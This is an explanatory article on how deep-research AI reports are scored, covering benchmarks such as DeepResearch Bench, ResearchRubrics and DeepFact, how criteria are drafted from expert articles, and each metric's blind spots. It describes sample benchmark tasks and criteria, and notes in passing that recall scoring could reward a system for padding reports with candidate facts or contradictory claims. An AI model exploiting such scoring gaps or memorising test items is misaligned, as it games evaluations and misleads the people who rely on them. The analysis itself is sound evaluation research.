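# Scoring deep-research reports on information recall, analysis and presentation

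## What deep-research systems produce and why it is hard to score

A deep-research system is an AI agent that takes an open question, plans searches, reads web pages over many steps and writes a long report with sources. OpenAI launched one of the early ones in February 2025. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a tool that works through hundreds of online sources in tens of minutes and returns a report "at the level of a research analyst". Google, Perplexity, xAI, Alibaba and ByteDance offer similar systems.

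It is hard to establish whether a given report lives up to that description, and researchers have tried several methods. Most recent methods use criteria and a judge model. A criterion is a single requirement that a report either meets or fails. For example, *DeepResearch Bench II* by Li, Du and colleagues (2026) requires a report on the Dutch museum scholar Peter van Mensch to give 1947 as his year of birth. A judge model is a language model that reads the report and decides whether it meets each criterion, or which of two reports is better. Some test makers also derive both the task and its criteria from a source article written by human experts. The van Mensch criterion came from a published history of museology.

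### From question to report

*Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides a deep-research system's work into four components. The first is query planning, which breaks the user's question into smaller ones. The system can send these out all at once, which is fast but fails when one sub-question depends on the answer to another. It can also take them in sequence, or explore a tree of possible searches and abandon the poor branches. If a user asks why small cities are losing workers, a sequence makes sense, because the system might look up population figures, find that most of the people leaving are graduates, and only then search for graduate jobs.

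The second component, information acquisition, covers searching, opening pages, calling other tools and filtering the results. Memory management is less visible. A long search finds more text than a model can use effectively at once, so the system stores some findings, revises them and drops others. Finally, it writes the answer, reconciling sources that disagree, organizing the material and adding references.

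In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches passages from a prepared index, usually by a fixed routine, and a model answers from them. A deep-research system chooses its own next step, so its report depends on a long series of choices about what to ask, which sources to believe and when to stop. A gap in the report may result from any of them. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) objects to scoring the final report alone because it reveals too little about how a system searched and reasoned. But companies mostly keep those steps hidden. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the report as the main thing an outsider can assess, and for commercial products there is little alternative.

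The reports are long. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, gave the same 101 prompts to three commercial systems and counted the words. Google's Gemini system averaged about 7,500 words a report, OpenAI's about 6,300 and Perplexity's about 1,800. OpenAI's longest report was almost 19,000 words. The prompts averaged only 88 words, so the systems chose most of what to include.

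### Why there is no answer key

Two competent analysts could answer the small-cities question with different reports, both good. One might build the case on wages and the other on housing, and even where they agreed on the cause, they would pick different figures to support it. Du and colleagues consider a definitive standard answer to such questions "almost impossible" to establish, and their human markers' scores support this view. Three people with relevant expertise scored the same four reports on each of 50 tasks. On 13 tasks, a standard measure of consistency between markers was negative, which happens when the markers differ more over a single report than the reports differ from one another. Du and colleagues dropped these tasks from part of their analysis. This is reasonable when testing an automatic method, but the dropped tasks are also evidence that the experts had no common view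 of which report was good on about a quarter of the questions.

Scoring is also hard because the web changes. Pages are edited or disappear, and a figure that is correct in April can be out of date by October. Test makers can use only facts that don't change, or write a time limit into the task, as Li and colleagues do for fast-changing topics. Both approaches make the test less like users' real questions, which are often about the present.

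Expert scoring also takes a lot of time. Du and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 30 to 60 minutes to review one report thoroughly. Their own study took 225 person-hours for 600 readings (three markers, 50 tasks, four systems), or between 22 and 23 minutes a reading, which is less than they recommend. Li and colleagues later compared eight systems on 132 tasks. A single expert reading all 1,056 reports at the recommended pace would need between 500 and 1,100 hours, and would have to start again when the next version of a system came out. A judge model, by contrast, cost Du and colleagues about 13 cents a query, which makes it hard to avoid using one for regular comparisons. The scores then depend heavily on what the judge model is given to base its decisions on.

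### Tests with fixed answers

One way to avoid the problem is to replace reports with questions that have a single short answer. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI did this with BrowseComp, released in April 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as a set of 1,266 questions, on subjects from entertainment to geography, that are hard to solve but have answers a marker can verify quickly. People wrote the questions and confirmed that existing models, including an early version of OpenAI's deep-research system, could not solve them.

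That had changed by June 2026, when the trade publication R&D World (2026) listed scores of 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 working as a single agent and 93.3% for a team of agents, both from Anthropic's own documentation. OpenRouter (2026), a company that gives customers access to many models, ran its own comparison in August and got 89.0% from its best combination of model and search provider. The strongest systems can now answer most BrowseComp questions, so the test has little room left to separate them.

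*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests breadth with 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, in which a system has to fill in a table from the web. One task requires the date, name, country, city and venue of every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from 2010 to May 2025, a table of 533 entries. The strictest measure, the success rate, counts a task only if the whole table is perfect. A more lenient measure scores individual cells using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the system entered is right) and recall (how much of the required content it entered). The best arrangement of mid-2025 models completed 5.1% of the tables perfectly, while its cell-level F1 averaged 57%. People working alone completed only 20% of the tables perfectly. These models are old and their scores are of historical interest, but the results show how severe all-or-nothing scoring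 becomes when an answer has hundreds of parts.

Fixed answers make marking easy. Wong and colleagues found that their automatic marking agreed with human markers about 98% of the time, a level that no method for marking whole reports approaches. But somebody has already done much of the thinking. A WideSearch task supplies the column headings, so the system doesn't have to work out which facts matter, and a BrowseComp answer needs no argument. This is Li and colleagues' main criticism of all such tests, among which they include the confusingly named Deep Research Bench from the company FutureSearch. A system can score well on these tests without showing that it can decide what to look for when the goal is open-ended, or combine what it finds into a coherent account.

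WideSearch requires the answer to each task to be a single table. Wong and colleagues had planned to include dedicated deep-research products, but these tended to return a long report with several tables scattered through it. The automatic marking could not process these reports, so they tested ordinary chat assistants with web access instead.

### RACE and FACT

DeepResearch Bench was an early attempt to score the reports themselves. Du and colleagues began with 96,147 logged queries from users of a chatbot with web search, used a model to pick out the 44,019 that called for deep research, and sorted these into 22 subject areas. Specialists with a doctorate or long experience then wrote 100 tasks, distributed across these areas in the same proportions as the queries. Du and colleagues devised two scoring methods, RACE for the quality of the writing and FACT for the citations.

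RACE uses four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. For each task, a judge model assigns weights to the dimensions several times, and RACE averages them. In an example that Du and colleagues include to guide the judge model, the task is a report on investing in suburban charging stations for electric cars. Insight has a weight of 0.35 and comprehensiveness 0.30, because the value of such a report lies in its verdict on feasibility. The judge model then writes weighted criteria for each dimension. These are marked on a scale rather than yes or no.

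The judge model then reads two reports side by side, the candidate and a reference report on the same task, and marks both on every criterion. Weighted sums turn the marks into one total for each report, and the final score is

candidate / (candidate + reference).

A candidate report whose total equals the reference's scores 0.5. If the candidate's total is 6 and the reference's is 8, the score is 6/(6 + 8), or about 0.43. Du and colleagues added the reference because judge models gave nearly every report a high mark when they saw one at a time. The formula makes the published scores easy to misread. Grok's system scored 40.2 out of 100, which means it earned about two thirds of the reference's marks, not 40% of the available marks. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportions rather than absolute values.

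The choice of reference is more troubling. Gemini's deep-research system wrote the reference reports, a Gemini model acted as judge, and Gemini's system came first, with 48.9 against 47.0 for OpenAI's. We would expect a system measured against its own earlier work to score near 50. This does not prove favouritism, but Sharma and colleagues have reason to worry about circularity when models write the criteria and the reference, then use both to judge reports. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, add that criteria a model writes anew for each task may omit what experts care about most, and that they make it hard to compare a system's weaknesses across tasks.

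RACE also can barely check whether a report's claims are true. It removes the citations before scoring because long reference lists interfered with the scores. The judge model sees only the task, the criteria and two reports from deep-research systems, so it must rely on its own memory to tell facts from fabrications.

FACT is supposed to cover that side. A judge model extracts each statement in the report that carries a link, merges duplicates, and records whether the text of the linked page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of these statements that are supported, calculated for each task and then averaged, with zero for a report that cites nothing. FACT also measures the average number of supported statements per task. Gemini's system averaged 111 with an accuracy of 81%, and Perplexity's averaged 31 with an accuracy of 90%. On a sample of 100 statements, the judge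 model's verdicts matched people's on 96% of those that people considered supported and 92% of the rest, so the checking itself seems sound.

A count of supported statements includes only those with a link. Han and colleagues point out that writers do not repeat a reference after every sentence, and that much of a report's substance is in the unlinked sentences. The count also does not reflect omissions, so a report could support 111 minor points and leave out the one that decides the question.

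### Human-written criteria

ResearchRubrics uses prompts and criteria written entirely by people, with no model drafting or seeding them. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, insist on this because people who only review a machine's list tend to accept its framing. They collected 101 prompts, from technical documentation to consumer advice, and 2,593 criteria, which took more than 2,800 hours of work. One person drafted each prompt with its criteria, a second reviewed the draft and sent it back until both were satisfied, and a third made the final check. An "expert" here is somebody with a strong scientific or technical background and skill in designing tasks, who works in a familiar area but is not necessarily a specialist in the prompt's topic.

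Each criterion has a weight from -5 to 5. Weights of 4 or 5 are for essential criteria, smaller positive weights are for desirable ones, and negative weights penalize faults such as a factual error or a digression. The judge model gives 1 if the report satisfies a criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 otherwise. The score is the weighted sum divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a report that fully meets a criterion worth 5, half meets one worth 3 and commits a fault worth -4 earns 5 + 1.5 - 4 = 2.5 out of a possible 8, or 31%. In late 2025, Gemini's system scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%.

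This is clearly better than having a model write the test. Scores no longer depend on a rival report, and negative weights allow a test to penalize errors as well as reward coverage. Li and colleagues still find the criteria too coarse. They argue that many criteria list a subject the report should address but not what a correct treatment would contain, so the judge model has to supply the missing knowledge.

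### Plausible, well cited and false

Li and colleagues contrast two ways of writing a criterion for the small-cities question. A topic-level criterion requires that the report "gave reasons for labor loss". A content-bearing criterion requires the report to state the expected conclusion, that small cities lose labour because of a mismatch in job structure, meaning that the jobs on offer do not fit the people who live there. Suppose a system makes up a plausible cause and reports that workers leave mainly because the cities have cut their bus services. The report would pass the topic-level criterion, and a judge model with no independent knowledge of these cities would have no grounds to object. It would fail the content-bearing criterion because it does not state the expected conclusion.

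In some fields, a judge model's own knowledge can make up for a vague criterion. Li and colleagues cite a criterion from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, that requires an answer to describe common causes of muscle weakness in infants. A model that knows enough medicine can spot a wrong cause. Relying on the judge's knowledge is risky in deep research, because people commission these reports when the answer lies outside what a model already knows. A high mark on topic-level criteria therefore mostly shows that the system planned its coverage well and organised the result.

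An accurate citation doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. Suppose a report states that small cities lost a third of their workers in five years and links to an estate agent's blog that gives this figure. FACT would count the statement as supported, even if the blogger invented the figure. Checking a claim against its cited source only shows whether the system reported that source faithfully. To find out whether the claim is true, an evaluator has to compare it with something more reliable.

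Negative criteria like those in ResearchRubrics would catch the bus services error if someone had anticipated it, but there are far too many possible wrong explanations to list. A criterion that states the right explanation excludes them all. Han and colleagues take a similar approach. They use the same list of 101 items for every report and add, for each task, a specialist's notes on what an adequate answer must contain.

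Li and colleagues break a source article into yes-or-no criteria that state the facts and conclusions a report should contain. They give each report three separate scores. Information recall is the share of required facts that the report states correctly. Analysis is the share of required conclusions, explanations and comparisons that it draws from those facts, and presentation is the share of requirements on structure, format and clarity that it meets.

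## Turning a human-written article into a task and a list of criteria

Li and colleagues worked backwards from articles that experts had already published, rather than commissioning experts to write model answers. The choice of articles therefore determines much of the test before anyone writes the criteria.

### Choosing the articles

Li and colleagues started with the tasks that Du and colleagues had collected for the earlier DeepResearch Bench. For each task, they looked for open-access reviews and reports on the same or a similar question in reputable journals, leading conferences, and company and government publications. These articles usually take weeks or months to write, and reviewers and editors check them before publication. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the articles are credible and close to expert consensus.

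Li and colleagues kept only articles whose licence lets other people adapt the text, since a detailed list of criteria reproduces much of an article's content. According to the licence records they added in May 2026, 129 of the final articles can be used for any purpose with credit, two cannot be used commercially, and one has no restrictions. This filter excludes articles under ordinary copyright, regardless of quality.

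Li and colleagues then checked the remaining articles by hand against four requirements. The work had to require extensive gathering of openly available information, and its conclusions had to involve substantial synthesis. Its findings could not depend on physical experiments, which a system that can only search, read and write cannot run. This requirement rules out much of chemistry and biology. Finally, a reader had to be able to reproduce the analysis without complex data mining or machine-learning models that give different results from run to run.

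Judging by their titles, some articles on the published list seem to fit these standards poorly. One assesses stocks of chub mackerel with several population models, and another is a statistical analysis of gold and silver as safe havens for investors. But a task may cover only part of its article, so the tasks for these two may use only sections that need no modelling.

The filters left 132 articles and 132 tasks across the earlier test's 22 fields. Half of the tasks are in English and half in Chinese. The subjects range from the magnetic compass of birds to the story elements of isekai manga, Japanese comics in which the hero ends up in another world. Science and technology has 23 tasks, finance and business 15, software development 13 and health 12, together nearly half the test. Eleven of the 22 fields have only two or three tasks each, too few to show that a system is good at, say, law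 or travel. The listed titles are all in English, so the Chinese tasks also seem to be based largely on English-language articles. A system that searches mainly Chinese pages may have a harder time finding the required facts.

### Four rules for a criterion

Every task must require both collecting information and doing some real analysis of it. Li and colleagues set four rules for the criteria.

Each criterion must be essential, which means the answer would be incomplete without the fact or reasoning it captures, and atomic, which means it checks only one thing. Li and colleagues give the example of axitinib, a cancer drug. If a single criterion required a report to name axitinib and explain how it works, the judge model would have no clear way to score a report that named the drug but got the mechanism wrong. They therefore split it into two criteria worth one mark each, one for naming the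 drug and one for explaining that it relieves a lack of oxygen and so makes immunotherapy more effective.

Each criterion must state the expected answer, as in the small-cities example, and any number in it must be exact. A margin of error is acceptable only where the system has to calculate the figure. Each figure also gets its own criterion, so if a task asks for an article's table of unemployment rates in five countries for each of two years, it needs ten criteria.

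The hardest of these to establish from one article is whether a criterion is essential, because another expert might have approached the subject differently. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to address this by sorting 3,079 Chinese financial research reports into 99 types, with a median of 30 reports each, and looking for the analytical questions that recurred within each type. A typical report covered only 54% of the questions for its type.

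Because the companies in these reports differ, the pooled requirements can specify what to analyse but not what to conclude. For example, a report on an oil producer must compare it with named competitors on like-for-like measures, but it earns the same completeness score whether or not the comparison is right. Wang and colleagues assess the soundness of the argument separately. Li and colleagues draw their criteria from a single article, which gives a narrower view but allows the criteria to include the answer.

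### From draft to finished list

A language model drafts the task and the criteria. Li and colleagues give it a passage from the article and tell it to treat the passage as a reference answer, work out a question that the passage would answer, and list everything a report should contain. It must write the task as an ordinary user would, without the field's technical terms. It must aim for 50 to 200 criteria, and if there are too many, it must narrow the task rather than drop criteria. It must not narrow the task by naming the companies or methods to look up, because finding them is part of the work. It also records the article's title and author so that the article can be added to a list of sources the tested systems may not use.

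*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of criteria-based evaluation, reports that criteria written by language models have systematic faults that extra computing power does not remove, and that a bad enough list may do more harm than no list. Li and colleagues worry mainly about fabrication, which is more common when a model works from a long text.

The second stage checks for this automatically. Li and colleagues run their marking program on the source article as if it were a submitted report. The article must pass at least 90% of its information-recall criteria and at least 90% of its analysis criteria. Otherwise, they discard the set and the model starts again. Presentation criteria do not count towards the threshold, which makes sense, since the article was not written to follow the format that the model invented for the task.

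In a set of average size, the threshold allows five of the 53 recall criteria and one of the 13 analysis criteria to fail without triggering a new attempt. The check can expose a criterion with no basis in the article, but not a trivial criterion, a missing one, or a mistake by the article's author. Because every article has to pass this check, an article's high score is not independent evidence of how well experts would do on the task.

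In the third stage, human annotators read all the tasks and criteria. They remove criteria that are redundant or contradict one another and rewrite ambiguous ones.

In the last stage, specialists in the relevant fields spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria. For information recall, they checked that each fact was essential to the answer or gave it real support, that it agreed fully with the article, and that a system could find it in public sources. For analysis, they checked that each criterion required reasoning rather than just looking something up, and that the conclusion helped to answer the question and followed from the evidence. For presentation, they checked that the criteria reflected any format the task had specified and encouraged a report that its intended reader could follow. They also looked for important points that the model had missed.

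Four hundred hours is about three hours a task, or two and a half minutes a criterion. Sharma and colleagues spent over an hour a criterion on ResearchRubrics, although that includes writing everything from scratch. Both groups object to tests in which a model writes the criteria and experts only review them, yet Li and colleagues' experts also started from a model's draft. Their method differs in that the model summarized an expert's article instead of relying on its own knowledge of the subject, so the reviewers could check the draft against the article.

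### The van Mensch task

Li and colleagues print their full instructions to the model, including two complete samples for it to imitate. One sample is the task on Peter van Mensch, the museum scholar. This task may not be among the 132 in the test, since its source does not appear on the published list of articles, though one entry on that list is blank.

The source is a chapter by Yun Shun Susie Chung in *A History of Museology*, which Bruno Brulon Soares edited in 2019. Museology is the study of museums, and much of the book concerns people active in the International Committee for Museology, known as ICOFOM. The task requires a system to

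- outline van Mensch's life and career;
- summarize his theories, including seven changes he saw in the way museums work and his classification of museum objects;
- analyse his role in international museology, especially his connections with the scholars Zbyněk Stránský and Ivo Maroević;
- evaluate his influence on the discipline and the profession;
- list all his major works in chronological order.

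The report must have four parts, called Biography, Points of view on museology, Main Works, and Analysis. The first two are also headings in Chung's chapter, so the model took some of the format from the source as well as the content.

The sample has 89 criteria: 67 for information recall, 19 for analysis and three for presentation. Suppose a system submits this very short report, invented here for illustration:

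> Peter van Mensch (born 1947) is a Dutch museologist. He began teaching at the Reinwardt Academy in Leiden in 1978, became a senior lecturer in theoretical museology in 1984, and was president of ICOFOM from 1989 to 1993. He saw museums moving from a focus on objects to a focus on interpretation, which was meant to make them better at educating the public. He also saw a move from national museums to local and community ones. His main works are "Museology and museums" (1988) and "Towards a Methodology of Museology" (1992). He was an influential figure in his field.

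Eight of the criteria, slightly shortened, would give these marks:

| Part | The report must | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | state that van Mensch was born in 1947 and is Dutch | 1 | Both facts are there |
| Recall | state that he became a senior lecturer in theoretical museology in 1982 | 0 | The year is wrong |
| Recall | list decentralization, from national towards local and community museums, among the seven changes | 1 | The report describes this change |
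| Analysis | explain that the shift from objects to interpretation was to strengthen museums' educational function | 1 | The report gives this purpose |
| Analysis | explain how decentralization relates to the rise of community museums and ecomuseums | 0 | The report mentions the change but does not explain it |
| Analysis | explain that as president he moved ICOFOM from sharing experience to theoretical research and standard terminology | 0 | The report gives only the dates |
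| Presentation | have the four required parts | 1 | All four are there |
| Presentation | list the works in strict chronological order and include every one | 0 | The order is wrong and most works are missing |

On these eight criteria, the report scores two out of three for recall, one out of three for analysis and one out of two for presentation. Its total score is the share of all criteria it passes, which is four out of eight, or 50%. Decentralization appears under both recall and analysis. The report passes the recall criterion by describing the change. To pass the analysis criterion, it would also have to connect the change with ecomuseums, which look after a community's environment and its old technology. Chung makes this connection in her chapter by tracing decentralization to the influence of ecomuseum thinkers such as André Desvallées.

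This report would score much lower on the full list. Thirty-eight of the 67 recall criteria each require one publication, most with page numbers. A system could get everything about van Mensch's life and ideas right, omit the bibliography, and score 29 out of 67 on recall, or 43%. The task asks for a complete list of works, so every title is formally essential, but a reader who wanted to understand van Mensch is unlikely to give "Museologists in a train to Helsinki" the same weight as his doctorate.

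Several criteria also break Li and colleagues' own rules. One criterion combines two facts, birth year and nationality. One of the presentation criteria requires clear subheadings, precise language and coherent logic. The requirement to include every work belongs under recall, where a report already loses a mark for a missing title. Two recall criteria cover the 1992 thesis, one under his career and one under his publications. The last title is cut off partway through, apparently because the passage given to the model was too.

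One criterion wrongly requires a report to state that van Mensch began teaching at the Reinwardt Academy "in Amsterdam" in 1978. Chung puts the academy in Leiden at that time, and it moved to Amsterdam only later. The invented report gives Leiden, so a strict judge model would penalize it for a correct statement. Only a careful human reader would catch the mistake. The automatic check would not have stopped it, since an article that fails one of 67 recall criteria still passes 98.5% of them.

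One of the analysis criteria may have a similar problem. It requires a report to explain why van Mensch counts as a "second-generation museologist", but François Mairesse's foreword to the same book puts him in the first generation. Mairesse groups ICOFOM members by period, so the two labels may not mean quite the same thing. Still, a system that followed the foreword would have trouble passing.

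The second sample, on circuits for reading computer memory, has a different weakness. The instructions tell the model to write like a non-expert and not to list what a system should look up, but the task gives the technical abbreviations of all thirteen circuit designs that the report's table must cover. This sample's source is on the list of 132 articles.

The finished criteria may not have the same faults, since annotators and experts worked on them afterwards. But a model tends to copy the examples it receives, so the reviewers probably had many faults to remove, with two and a half minutes for each criterion.

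### The size of the finished set

Li and colleagues ended up with 9,430 criteria. The average task has 52.9 for information recall, 12.8 for analysis and 5.7 for presentation, about 71 in all, compared with 26 in ResearchRubrics. Roughly three quarters of the criteria concern recall, so a system's total score depends mostly on the facts it finds. These proportions follow from the rules, because a table of figures breaks down into dozens of separate facts, whereas an article usually has only a handful of main conclusions and a task can set only a limited number of format requirements.

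Multiplying the published per-task averages by the 132 tasks gives about 9,415 criteria, 15 fewer than the stated total of 9,430. The gap is too small to affect any comparison between systems, and later work has kept the larger figure, including the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which used the set to evaluate a new system in September.

The company Mercor runs a public leaderboard that uses 130 tasks and 9,287 criteria from Li and colleagues' test. The two tasks it leaves out may be the ones whose source articles forbid commercial use. Mercor calls the criteria "expert-written", which overstates the experts' role. Experts wrote the articles and reviewed the criteria, but a language model drafted each list.

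## What information recall measures

The formula for information recall is:

recall = required facts stated correctly / required facts.

Each required fact is one recall criterion. Li and colleagues weight all criteria equally, so a report that meets 21 of 53 scores about 40%.

The judge model gives 1 only if the report clearly meets the criterion, and any number must appear explicitly and match. It must also quote the sentence that earned the mark. It gives -1 if the report credits the fact to the source article, which systems may not use. The instructions define 0 as not mentioning the fact, and they provide no mark for misstating it. A report that misstates the fact can't get 1, so in practice it also gets 0. A recall score therefore doesn't distinguish missing facts from misstated ones, although a misstated fact is usually worse for someone relying on the report.

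A single percentage also doesn't show how the missing facts are distributed. A report that covers two of five subtopics completely and ignores the rest might score 40%, the same as one that gives two facts in every five on each subtopic. To address this, *DRBench Pro* (2026) keeps each criterion's place in a tree of related facts and calculates separate scores for breadth (coverage across different lines of research) and depth (coverage along a chain of connected facts).

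### Recall, precision and citation accuracy

Recall depends only on the required facts in a report. Precision, the share of a report's claims that are true, also depends on its other claims. Suppose a task has 50 required facts and four systems each submit a report, with each fact taking up one claim.

| Report | Required facts stated correctly | Other true claims | False claims | Recall | Precision |
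|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| B | 20 | 0 | 30 | 40% | 40% |
| C | 20 | 80 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Reports A and B have the same recall, although most of B's claims are false. The 30 false claims do not lower B's score, so a system scores highest by including everything that might be on the list. It could even get credit for giving two different birth years for the same person, since one sentence that meets the criterion is enough and the judge model's instructions do not cover contradictions.

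Report C shows why the list of criteria can't also be used to measure precision. Only 20 of its 100 claims are on the list, but the other 80 are true. Marking them wrong because the source article doesn't contain them would give C a precision of 20%. This calculation works only when the list contains every acceptable answer, as in WideSearch, where an extra row in the table is an error. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) also scores both precision and recall, using questions whose answers break down into a known set of claims and supporting sub-claims. An open-ended report has no fixed set of acceptable claims, so somebody has to check its claims against outside evidence.

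FACT measures citation accuracy, which is different again because it doesn't depend on whether the cited statements are important or their sources are true. A required fact counts toward recall with or without a citation. *ReportBench* (2025), which has systems write surveys of academic literature, shows how much these measures can differ. In reports from OpenAI's system, 79% of the cited statements matched their sources, and models with web access judged 96% of the uncited statements to be true. But the reports cited only about 3% of the works on the reference lists. They cited ten works each on average, too few for high recall. Gemini's reports cited 32 works each but reached only 3.6%, because a smaller share of those works was relevant.

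### What recall shows about the search

Li and colleagues define information recall as covering working out what to look for, finding it among many different sources, and checking its reliability by considering who published it and comparing sources. The judge model receives the report, the task, the criteria and the details of the source article, but no record of this process.

A system that produces Peter van Mensch's year of birth from its training data gets the same mark as one that compared three biographies, but a system that found the year and left it out of the report gets no credit. Low recall could result from poor planning, poor searching or poor selection at the writing stage, and the score doesn't show which.

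Some tests also measure the search more directly. *DR³-Eval* (2026) gives systems a fixed collection of documents, including a known set that a good answer needs. It measures how many of those the report cites, separately from how many of the required points the report covers. *Characterizing Deep Research* multiplies the credit for each claim by the share of its supporting sub-claims that are right, so a system that has memorized the answer without the support earns little. Both measures still rely on the system's output, and a system can cite a document it hardly used.

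### Hard cases

The formula assumes that each required fact has one correct version, and that the source article contains it. Research subjects are often less tidy.

Suppose an article from 2023 puts a country's urban railways at 9,000 km, and a report gives 10,200 km, the correct figure for 2025. Li and colleagues require tasks on fast-changing subjects to include a time limit. If the task includes one, the report has ignored an instruction and deserves to lose the mark. If the people preparing the task didn't notice that the subject was changing and left the limit out, the report loses the mark for being up to date.

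They may not notice, because some facts look more settled than they are. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an older set of scientific claims. One claim, labelled true, is that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind the label found no increase, but later studies that followed patients for longer found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The later studies cover a wider range of conditions, so they do not directly contradict the older one, but a report that repeated the claim without qualification would now mislead readers.

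When two reputable sources give different figures, the criterion contains the one from the source article. A report that gives only the other figure fails, however good its source. A report that gives both passes, but so does one that states the article's figure as undisputed fact, so a report earns no extra credit for noting the disagreement.

Li and colleagues require any criterion about another study's finding to name that study. In their example, a report must cite a 2016 paper in *PLoS Genetics* as stating that 4.8% of viruses contain sequences from their hosts. The criterion stays accurate even if another study finds a different percentage, because the 2016 paper still reported 4.8%. The disadvantage is that a report can meet the criterion only by citing that particular paper.

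Li and colleagues require recall criteria to agree fully with the source article, so the article's mistakes become required facts. A report with the right answer then fails for not repeating the mistake. The automatic check can't catch this, because the article meets any criterion that copies its own error. Such an error is harder to find than the wrong city in the van Mensch sample, which a reviewer could have found by rereading the chapter. Here the reviewer has to know the subject or check other sources. The published rules include no procedure for correcting an error in the article, and an expert who followed them literally could only delete the criterion.

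A report gets no credit for including an important fact that the article omits, and no penalty for leaving it out, because every criterion comes from the article. The expert reviewers did look for important points missing from the model's draft, but they were comparing the draft with the article.

The rules for **a number that needs calculation** are more flexible, since they permit a margin of error. Suppose an article reports that output rose from 312 to 351 units, an increase of 12.5%. A system that finds the rounded figures 310 and 350 will calculate 12.9%. This passes if the criterion allows half a percentage point either way. It fails if the criterion gives no margin, because the judge model's instructions then require an exact match. The two output figures get no margin, so "about 350" fails. If the article states the percentage, a report that gives both output figures but doesn't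 calculate the percentage should fail the criterion for the increase.

In most of these cases, a report can lose a mark for a true statement. The rules make marking consistent by treating the article as correct and complete, which is reasonable for comparing systems on the same tasks. As a result, a report with 40% recall has not necessarily omitted or misstated the other 60% of the facts.

### DeepFact: checking claims against the wider literature

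An evaluator has to start from a report's own claims to find out how much of the report is true. Huang and colleagues check these claims, cited or not, against the wider literature, since a cited source may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. They built DeepFact-Eval, an automatic checker, and DeepFact-Bench, a set of claims to test it on.

The checker assesses one sentence at a time, using the whole report as context. It writes several search queries, retrieves documents and summarizes them. It then looks in each document for answers to detailed follow-up questions, since a summary can omit an important condition. If the evidence is still insufficient, the checker searches a second time before giving a verdict with reasons.

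Each sentence gets one of three verdicts. It is supported if sources cover every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. It is contradictory if a reliable source refutes some part and no equally strong source defends that part. Otherwise it is inconclusive. The result differs from recall when two equally good sources disagree on a figure, because a sentence that states either figure as fact does not count as supported. Huang and colleagues combine contradictory and inconclusive sentences as "unsupported" in the final scores, so an unsupported claim is not necessarily false.

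To make the test set, Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student proposed research questions from their specialism, and three deep-research systems wrote reports answering them. The students then checked 40 claims from each of the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the others, mostly real sentences altered to contain an error. One alteration changed "about one per 1,000" bacterial cells to one in 300, and another swapped the findings of two papers.

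Working alone, the students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set contained planted errors. The result mainly shows that specialists miss many subtle errors in a long report, and is weaker evidence of how well they judge ordinary claims.

The students then reviewed the same claims three more times. Each time, they saw a stronger automatic checker's verdict and reasons and decided whether to change their answer. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, they corrected 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing a correct verdict, and a wrong verdict misled them on only 2.8%.

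The finished set has 944 claims from 20 reports, 621 of them reserved for testing. The process took more than 400 hours of experts' time. Excluding the planted errors, 27.0% of the test claims were unsupported. The researchers favored claims that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful, so this figure does not estimate how much of a typical report is unsupported.

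DeepFact-Eval judged 83.4% of the test claims correctly with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The best of the older fact-checking programs, which mostly rely on short search extracts, scored 58.5%. Calling every claim supported would have scored about 59%, based on the published proportions. A general deep-research agent repurposed as a checker scored 69.1%, but it accepted nearly every claim, including many of the planted errors.

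The comparison is somewhat circular. Two of the three checkers whose verdicts the students reviewed were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so DeepFact-Eval helped shape the answers that Huang and colleagues later used to score it. They acknowledge that repeated revisions can bias the answers towards a checker's tendencies, and they plan fresh expert reviews to correct this.

Results on other people's data are therefore useful. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts matched 84.6% of the labels in a sample from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, but only 55% of those in a sample from ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions. Experts then rejudged 30 of the disputed ExpertQA claims without seeing the original labels or DeepFact-Eval's verdicts, and their judgments matched DeepFact-Eval's on 28. This suggests that many of ExpertQA's labels were wrong, but the disputes are hard to settle because ExpertQA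 doesn't include reasons for its labels.

### DEER: checking claims against the report's own sources

DEER, by Han and colleagues, also covers uncited claims, but it requires less searching because it looks for evidence only on the pages that the report cites. It splits the report into separate claims and sorts them into six types. It checks three types: claims with their own citation, claims that rely on a citation elsewhere in the same section, and claims that rely on one in an earlier section. It does not check summaries of the report's own content, statements that need no citation, or factual claims with no identifiable source.

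Han and colleagues illustrate this with a short passage about solar panels. The first sentence states that a type of solar cell has exceeded 45% efficiency in the laboratory, and cites a source. The second attributes the improvement to layers of different materials, without a citation. The program traces this claim to the first sentence and checks it against the same source. A third sentence states the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. Nothing earlier in the passage could support this, so the program classes it as unsourced and does not check it.

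Tracing claims back in this way greatly increases the coverage. Only 62.5% of the claims that Han and colleagues consider verifiable had their own citation, and they estimate that the full procedure covers about 91%. A judge model then decides whether each cited page supports the claim. The result closest to precision is called Claim Factuality:

Claim Factuality = supported claims / verifiable claims.

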